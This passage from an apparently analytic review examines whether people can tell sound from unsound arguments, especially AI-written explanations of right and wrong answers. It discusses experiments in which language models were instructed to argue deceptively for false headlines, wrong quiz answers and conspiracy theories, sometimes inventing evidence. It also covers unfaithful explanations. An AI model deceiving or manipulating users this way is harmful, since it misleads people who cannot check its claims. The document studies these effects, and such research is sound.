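| Valid arguments accepted | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 71% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 29% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 11% | 44% |
| d′ | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| c | +0.9 | −0.6 |

People rejected nine out of ten invalid arguments when they found the conclusion unbelievable, but fewer than three out of ten when they found it believable. They also rejected almost half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias, and later experiments have found it many times.

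By these figures, a believable conclusion makes people both more lenient and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The change in leniency is well established. The loss of discrimination is contested, because d′ can mislead when impressions of valid and invalid arguments vary by different amounts. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, tested for this difference by collecting confidence ratings as well as verdicts, and concluded that belief changes only response bias. Other researchers have disputed their analysis. Either way, readers will probably accept a flawed argument if they find its conclusion believable.

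Prior belief may also affect how people respond to unnecessary scientific detail. As Weisberg and colleagues describe it, *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* found that people gave higher ratings to studies with neuroscience only when they already agreed with the conclusions. But it had no comparison group without neuroscience, so people may just have preferred studies they agreed with.

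### Confident speakers

Listeners tend to believe confident speakers more than hesitant ones, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. It works well if speakers are confident mainly when they know the subject. A speaker who is always confident can exploit it, at least until someone notices an error.

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), participants acting as jurors assessed witnesses who differed in how sure they were of their testimony. Participants found confident witnesses more credible at first. When part of the testimony turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been sure of that part lost more credibility than witnesses who had expressed doubt about it, and could end up less credible overall. Tenney and colleagues infer that people care about calibration, meaning how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy,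 and use confidence as a substitute until they have evidence of calibration.

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) found that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how advisers express it. Advisers benefited at first from expressing confidence, whether in words or through their manner. After participants learned how the advisers had actually performed, they thought worse of those who had made overconfident claims than of cautious advisers. They still preferred advisers with an overconfident manner, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that had proved false. In all these experiments the researchers revealed the truth, but listeners who never learn of an adviser's error have no such reason to withdraw their trust.

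### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people could not be as gullible as some of this research suggests. If listeners often suffered for believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would not have lasted. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must have ways of deciding whom and what to believe, which they call epistemic vigilance. On this account, listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and whether the message fits what they already know. A speaker who cannot get a listener to take her word can offer an argument, which the listener can assess without trusting her.

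Hugo Mercier, one of these researchers, makes a stronger claim in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues, contrary to truth-default theory, that people are more likely to reject a true message that conflicts with their beliefs than to accept a false one. He also argues that propaganda, election campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and succeed mainly with people who already lean towards the message. In his view, many false rumours spread because they fit existing opinions and believing them has few consequences for the believer.

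The best experimental evidence concerns how people judge other people's arguments. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had participants solve logic problems and write down their reasons. The participants then assessed answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people, but one set was their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. People seem to be lazy about their own reasoning and considerably more critical when someone else is trying to convince them.

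Motivation also affects how people judge arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students heard either strong or weak arguments for requiring a comprehensive exam before graduation. The strong arguments included data on how standards had risen elsewhere, and the weak ones included the success of a friend who had taken a similar exam. Students who expected the rule to apply to them were persuaded mainly by the strong arguments, whoever made them. Students who expected it to begin in ten years paid more attention to whether the source was an expert commission or a high school class. One interpretation is that people use superficial cues when a question isn't worth much thought, which is also how Langer and colleagues explained the difference between small and big favours.

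Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large replication project, did not reproduce a related finding that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, did find the effect using a procedure they considered better.

A deeper limitation is that researchers in this tradition classify arguments as "strong" or "weak" by testing whether they produce favourable thoughts in other readers. An argument that impresses most people because it contains a well-hidden falsehood would count as strong. The experiments show that motivated readers notice weaknesses that similar readers can see, but they leave open what happens when hardly any of those readers can see the weakness. The logic problems used by Trouche and colleagues avoid this objection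 because they have correct answers, but they also give participants everything they need to find the error.

### When the reader lacks the knowledge to check

Suppose a human salesman tells the customer about the invented cancellation fee, and she has no policy document to consult. Researchers who emphasise fluency would expect her to judge the claim by how easy it is to process. She should be more likely to believe a clear, familiar-sounding, confident statement than a halting one, whether or not the fee exists, so she would barely be able to tell true claims from false ones.

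Sperber and Mercier would not expect her to detect the falsehood either, since vigilance cannot supply facts she doesn't have. They would expect her to ask whether the salesman stands to gain from misleading her and whether such a fee sounds likely. If she distrusts him, or the claim conflicts with something she believes, they would expect her to reject it however well he puts it. She would reject a true claim from him just as readily, so on their account she would typically err by being too suspicious.

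Both accounts make the same prediction about the most dangerous case, a false claim that comes from a source she trusts and fits what she already believes. Cancellation fees are common, so she would probably accept this one. Their predictions differ for a polished claim from a source she has reason to doubt. Most experiments on repetition and ease of reading don't test that case, because they give participants no particular reason to distrust whoever wrote the statements.

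## Experiments in which an AI argues for a false claim

A language model can argue for a false claim as readily as for a true one, so researchers can show people arguments for both sides written by the same model. If people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, the true side should have an advantage even when the model argues equally hard for both.

### Explanations of true and false headlines

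In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 1,192 Americans, about half of whom judged news headlines while the rest judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw whether an AI system called each one true or false, and could then revise the rating. Half of the AI's verdicts were deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true. Some people saw only the verdicts, and others also read an explanation of each one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025) reports the results for the 589 people who judged headlines.

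GPT-3, which is now several generations old, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it continue the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", regardless of whether the headline was true. They then selected the most relevant and least repetitive results and checked them by hand, so people saw better explanations than GPT-3 typically produced.

These are the average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the published regression coefficients:

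| | Honest verdict | Honest verdict with explanation | Deceptive verdict | Deceptive verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Without explanations, people rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a deceptive verdict than after an honest one. Explanations widened this difference by 0.32, to 1.03. For true headlines, a deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points, and explanations widened the difference by another 0.40. (Danry and colleagues give 1.72 and 0.72 for true headlines, but those coefficients measure how far the effects on true and false headlines differ.)

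After reading deceptive explanations, people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones, but their average belief in the false headlines was still below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The explanations made people less sure that these headlines were false but did not convince most people that the headlines were true.

With trivia, a deceptive verdict was about as persuasive alone as with an explanation. People rated false trivia at 2.29 after an honest verdict, 3.48 after a deceptive one, and 3.47 after a deceptive one with an explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because they have little at stake. People may also know less about trivia, since they rated their knowledge of false trivia lower than their knowledge of false headlines. Someone who doesn't know whether Bugatti makes its cars in Italy has little reason to reject a verdict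 of "true", even without an explanation.

### Who resisted, and which explanations failed

People who do well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, are usually better at recognising false news. Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that a high score protected people from deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. But they used only three questions from the test, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

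They also report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. This claim is based on a coefficient of 0.18, but that is an interaction term and has to be added to the other terms that involve knowledge. The sum is −0.05, so people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed these headlines about as much as everyone else did. With honest explanations, the sum is −0.18. Self-rated knowledge normally went with less belief in false headlines, and deceptive explanations removed most of that difference. People rated their knowledge after reading the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

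Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. The most hopeful result is that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (the coefficient is −0.35). The preprint mistakenly describes this as an increase in belief, but the published version describes it correctly. The researchers conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could protect them.

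The evidence for this is thin. The experiment used only 11 false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. The invalid explanations accompanied some of the least plausible stories, such as Dick Cheney's execution at Guantanamo Bay, so people may have rejected the story rather than the logic. One of the valid explanations, for a headline about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook, did little more than repeat the headline. Danry and colleagues say they analysed only ratings from people who saw explanations, but the published table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for all participants. If that number is right, some of the difference comes from people who saw no explanation.

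By the same coefficients, belief in false headlines was 0.57 points higher after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, even when both were logically invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. These results are consistent with people noticing some bad logic, as they do in experiments with syllogisms, but fall well short of showing that people can rely on logic to catch a false explanation.

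### Do false explanations persuade more than true ones?

Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest explanations. For true headlines, the average change was 0.94 points with deceptive explanations and 0.54 with honest ones.

They did not commit to this comparison before seeing the data, so it deserves less confidence than a preregistered one. They also measured the absolute size of each change, which ignores how far a rating could move. The averages imply that people rated false headlines at about 2.0 before they saw any feedback, so an honest explanation could lower that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three.

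One way to correct for this is to divide each change by the distance available:

- An honest explanation of a false headline moved people nearly 40% of the way to "definitely false". A deceptive one moved them just over 20% of the way to "definitely true".
- True headlines started at about 3.3. An honest explanation moved people about 30% of the way to "definitely true", and a deceptive one moved them about 40% of the way to "definitely false".

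On this measure, honest explanations moved people further than deceptive ones when the headline was false, and deceptive explanations moved them further when it was true. In both cases, the explanation that called the headline false had the larger effect, so people seem to have been easier to talk out of believing a headline than into believing it. Other ways of adjusting for how far people could move would give somewhat different figures, but the data do not show that deception itself makes an explanation more persuasive. It is still worrying that honest explanations were not consistently more persuasive than deceptive ones.

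### A persuader who argues for right and wrong answers

An AI that people can question might be easier to catch than one that gives a single explanation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a ten-question quiz. For each question, quiz takers chose between two answers while chatting with a partner who had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. A second study used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and included questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance.

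The set-up resembles the single-advocate experiments used to study AI oversight, and it allows a direct test of whether people can discriminate between good and bad advice. If choosing against the persuader counts as flagging the argument, the accuracy figures can be converted into d′:

| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Approximate d′ |
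|---|---|---|---|
| None, first study | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.1 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.1 |
| None, second study | 75.3% | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.2 |

(For people without a persuader, the calculation uses their unaided accuracy in both columns. It also treats averages over many people and questions as if they came from one person, so small differences in d′ mean little.)

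Claude lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, about twice the effect of the human persuaders. DeepSeek lowered it by 17.5 points. Participants still answered more than half of the questions correctly when the AI argued for a wrong answer.

In the first study, d′ was practically the same with Claude, a human or nobody. Claude made people more likely to choose whatever it argued for, but its arguments did not make them better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its false arguments lowered scores by 15.1 percentage points and its true ones raised them by 12.2, but Liu and colleagues point out that a score of about 70% has less room to rise than to fall. On the bell-curve scale that d′ uses, Claude's influence was equal in both directions, at 0.40. In the second study, d′ fell, apparently because DeepSeek was better at misleading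 people than at informing them.

True claims had an advantage in these quizzes because of what people already knew. People would have answered about 70% of the questions correctly without help, and a false argument had to overcome that knowledge. On a question where people could only guess, an influence of the same size would raise accuracy from 50% to about 66% when Claude was right and lower it to about 34% when Claude was wrong. Lay readers of an explanation on an unfamiliar subject are closer to guessing.

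Liu and colleagues examined the chats to find out why Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and humans wrote about 14. Claude also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them often. This fits the older finding that listeners treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. But the researchers did not vary the wording, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Confident language may explain part of the effect, or it may only be correlated with the actual cause.

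People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points over the quiz. The share who followed it to a right answer did not fall significantly. General suspicion of Claude should have lowered both shares, so people may have learned to notice something about its false arguments, though Liu and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis. People showed no such learning with human persuaders.

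### Conspiracy theories and politics

People change quiz answers easily, but they often hold political beliefs and conspiracy theories for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Because the AI was arguing for the truth, the result might mean that good evidence persuades people when it is presented patiently.

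In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a 2026 preprint, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

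These participants had no firm opinion to defend, so the experiment comes close to a fair test of whether truth is more persuasive than falsehood. Arguments for the truth were no more persuasive than arguments for false claims. They were more persuasive when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, because the AI then became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. False claims therefore seem to need false evidence to persuade people. If a persuader may invent evidence and readers cannot check it, arguing for the wrong side loses its main disadvantage.

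In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Methods that made models more persuasive, such as special training or instructions, also tended to make their claims less accurate. The inaccuracies were not necessarily what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of true ones, and people may be responding to the number of claims. Either way, any persuasiveness the models lost by making false claims was smaller than what they gained by making more claims.

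Most of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to donate need not involve a false claim, so these results don't measure how well people detect falsehoods. They suggest, however, that comparisons with ordinary human persuaders, like the one in the quiz experiment, now understate how persuasive AI can be.

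### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations written to keep people's trust in a wrong answer, whereas the persuaders in the previous experiments tried to change what people believed. The researchers showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and said what they based the rating on.

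In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they rated right answers 4.59 on average and wrong answers 4.53, which was not a statistically significant difference. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. People therefore did distinguish between right and wrong answers when they could check them against what they knew. The comparison is imperfect because people who spot an error are likely to credit their own knowledge afterwards, which removes successful detections from the first group.

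The difficulty of the question mattered more. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 versus 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions. This agrees with the quiz results, in which people's own knowledge protected them, and it suggests that this protection is weakest on the questions where they most need help.

People would probably trust a typical wrong answer less than these figures suggest, because Fan and colleagues discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment began. A rating of 4.5 is also just above the middle of the scale, and a participant who gave it might still have looked up the answer before acting on it.

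### Warnings and corrections

People in the headline experiment did not learn that some of the AI's feedback was deceptive until they had given their last rating. A user who knows that her assistant makes mistakes might be more careful than they were. The experiment also doesn't show whether learning of the deception would have undone the explanations' effect.

Liu and colleagues gave quiz takers a mild warning that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Claude and DeepSeek still misled many of them, even with money at stake, so a vague warning is not enough to prevent this. Because everyone with a partner received the same warning, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

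A stronger general warning might only shift people's response bias. The gradual learning in the quiz looks more useful, because people became better at resisting false arguments without becoming significantly more likely to reject true ones. But they had ten questions and a persuader that was wrong about half the time. Someone whose assistant is wrong once in fifty answers would see far fewer errors to learn from.

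Specific corrections have better support. They worked for repeated statements, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that they also work for conspiracy theories. After an AI had talked people into believing a theory, a second conversation that corrected the AI's claims reversed the increase in belief. Researchers can use such corrections to debrief participants, but they are less helpful to ordinary users because they require someone who already knows which claims were false.

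## Experiments in which an AI explains a wrong answer

Most wrong answers come from AI systems that nobody has told to deceive. The model makes a mistake and explains the wrong answer as fluently as it would explain a right one. To test whether people notice these mistakes, researchers show them a mix of right and wrong AI answers and include explanations only for some people or some questions. If explanations help, people should reject more wrong answers when they see explanations, without rejecting more right ones.

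An explanation might help readers notice that an answer is wrong. Supporting a wrong answer usually requires a false fact or a bad step, and the explanation shows that error to the reader.

### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

The first results were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from an older kind of AI, trained for one narrow task. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people who checked factual claims with ChatGPT relied too much on its explanations when these were wrong. People who had some form of help were also overconfident. Their confidence in their wrong judgements averaged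 above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study was small, with 16 people in each group.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

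Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered half the questions wrongly. The researchers prepared its responses with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and varied whether each included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

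When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. People also rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale.

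Mishra and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on a more practical task. They showed 240 people used-car listings with photographs and specifications, and asked whether each price was reasonable. The AI gave its opinion on each car, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference.

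People's overall accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, but this gain depended on how often the AI was right:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9

If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Explanations made people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is usually right.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI had called each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. People could open two documents containing evidence with one click. They could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39.5% when they saw an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% when they saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. These differences were not significant.

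If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, these results can be converted into the measures from signal detection theory:

| | Wrong answers caught, without → with explanation | Right answers rejected, without → with explanation | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | 22% → 17% | 33% → 22% | −0.3 → −0.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 32% → 23% | 27% → 20% | 0.2 → 0.1 |
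| Mishra and colleagues | 40% → 38% | 30% → 25% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | 64% → 61% | 27% → 24% | 1.0 → 1.0 |

In all four comparisons, people given explanations rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Some of the differences in rejection rates could easily be due to chance, but they all point in the same direction. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general.

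Values of d′ are not comparable between studies because the questions differed so much. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people may also have chosen to do more research when they merely felt unsure, so the 64% is probably higher than the share of errors they recognised.

### Reasoning traces and dual explanations

Many AI systems show users a reasoning trace or a summary of one. A trace might be more useful than an explanation written afterwards, because it can include doubts and abandoned attempts. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that readers probably could not solve.

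In one experiment, high school graduates each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering schools. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, had answered four of them wrongly. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a dual explanation. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and dual explanations afterwards.

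Palod and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught follows from these two figures:

wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For dual explanations, this is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1%. The other groups work out as follows, with d′ and c calculated from the same figures:

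| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.5 | +0.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures. It puts the share of wrong answers caught at 46.0% with a trace and 45.8% with the answer only.)

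The abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and dual explanations as the only kind that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The tables do not support this contrast. People who saw traces were as accurate as people who saw dual explanations, and both groups were more accurate than people who saw only the answer. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by at most two, whereas traces that merely persuaded people would have raised both by about the same amount.

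Traces shifted people's response bias toward accepting answers, while dual explanations left it unchanged. A dual explanation would therefore be better for someone who loses more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one.

Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but it was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and dual explanations (40.9%).

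These results are tentative because the groups were small and the paper reports no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points, which is as large as the advantage of dual explanations over no explanation. The 15-point effect of traces on right answers is more than twice its standard error, but a difference that large is more likely to appear by chance among this many comparisons than in a single one.

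A trace may help readers who cannot solve the problem by letting them notice that the model is struggling. After each question, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A tidy explanation written afterwards would hide the model's struggle, and participants found the one-sided explanations helpful more often than the traces (83% versus 57%).

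### Clinicians and innovation evaluators

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners, from medical students to radiology residents, on chest X-rays. The practitioners saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with a written explanation, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, both, or neither.

According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, when the AI was wrong, practitioners made more mistakes with written explanations than with heat maps, even though they found them more trustworthy and easier to understand. Radiologists had rated the quality of each explanation separately from the diagnosis. When a wrong diagnosis came with a good explanation, practitioners were right only about 40 to 50% of the time, whatever form the explanation took.

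Heat maps are easier to check than written explanations because a doctor can compare them with the X-ray at a glance. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and the map highlights a shoulder, something has gone wrong. A sentence about "opacities" in the lungs may fit many X-rays, so the doctor has to examine the image again to see whether it fits this one.

Experience also gave little protection in judging competition entries. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened submissions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some also saw its written reasons. A conference version of the paper (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the written reasons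 influenced people's subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the experiment in which AI recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. When the AI also gave reasons, evaluators followed it more often, but their decisions were no better than without AI. They were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject a submission, so they turned down more projects that an independent expert panel would have kept.

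This finding needs some caution because it seems to depend on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper reported that evaluators did better with either form of AI help than without it. Also, a "wrong" recommendation in this experiment is one that the expert panel disagreed with, and experts often disagree about which young projects are promising, whereas an exam problem has a definite answer.

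### An apparent exception

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) reported that explanations made people slightly less likely to follow an AI. They asked 80 people whether songs from past Eurovision Song Contests had come first or last. After answering for ten songs, participants saw an AI's predictions, half of which were wrong, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers called bogus explanations. For these, the researchers picked a random line from each song, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write the explanation.

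Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The group with explanations had also been more accurate before seeing any predictions (70% versus 63%), which gave them better reason to keep their answers. People in both groups rarely changed their minds, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. The study is therefore weak evidence against the other results.

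The study is more interesting as a test of whether people notice unfaithful explanations. The participants knew that the AI had worked from the lyrics, the country and the artist's name. Some explanations nevertheless praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have heard. No participant mentioned this when asked what they thought of the explanations.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance can be a sensible choice, because checking takes effort and people do it when they expect it to be worthwhile. Psychologists often explain overreliance instead as a bias or a failure of attention.

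Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability p that an answer is wrong, and accepting a wrong answer would cost her L. If she checks, she has a probability q of finding the error, and the effort costs her C. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C

The customer choosing between insurance payments would lose 30 euros if she wrongly chose the monthly plan. If her assistant gives bad advice one time in fifty, her expected loss is 60 cents. Multiplying 30 by 12 is worth doing because it takes a few seconds and would certainly reveal a false total. Finding the policy document to check a cancellation fee might take 15 minutes, which few people would spend to avoid an expected loss of 60 cents.

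An explanation can affect this decision in two opposite ways. It can point to a fact or step that the reader can test, which makes checking easier or more likely to succeed. It can also reassure her, which lowers her estimate of p and makes checking seem unnecessary. A fluent explanation that gives her nothing to test can only reassure her.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, in five experiments with 731 participants in total. An AI told people which exit a maze led to and was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI also highlighted its path, because they could follow the path and see whether it crossed a wall. The highlighted path made little difference in easy mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right.

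A maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a proposed path by following the line. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that most explanations in earlier experiments did not. This would explain why people working with an AI that explains itself rarely do better than either alone.

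The account can explain several of the results above. Kim and colleagues paid participants the same amount whatever they answered, so participants lost no money by accepting a wrong answer and had little reason to check. Palod and colleagues did pay for accuracy, but not enough to encourage much checking. A guess earned 12.5 cents on average and an answer known to be right earned 25 cents, so checking could add at most 12.5 cents. That is less than a minute's basic pay, which was three dollars for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, and the exam problems take much longer than a minute to solve.

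Two results also directly suggest that explanations reassured people. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57% of people with one. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

Some contradictions are easy to notice, and if the account is right, people should catch more of these. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though,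 and they may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

Mishra and colleagues found no such benefit when they showed people that the AI's own assessments conflicted. Some participants saw the AI's overall verdict on a car along with separate verdicts based on its photographs and its specifications. When the separate verdicts disagreed, these participants overrode wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the overall verdict (46.7% versus 46.2%). Unlike the population figures, the disagreement did not show them which verdict was wrong. When the separate verdicts agreed, they overrode only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the overall verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally likely to be right whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, but people seem to have taken agreement as confirmation.

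A weakness of this account is that effort and expected loss are hard to measure. If people fail to check, one can always say afterwards that checking must have seemed not worth the effort. The maze experiments avoid this problem by varying the difficulty and the payment in advance, but most of the other studies do not. It is also doubtful that people calculate at all when they overlook something as simple as the population figures. The people who accepted answers that came with contradictory explanations, about 70%, may have seen no reason to check or may never have noticed that there was anything to check.

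### Sources, dual explanations and questions

Linking to sources is the best-supported remedy. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised the share of wrong answers that people caught from 21.8% to 31.8%, and the share of right answers they accepted from 67.2% to 73.4%. People thus got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sources also helped when Theta gave an explanation, but people then caught only 23.1% of the wrong answers.

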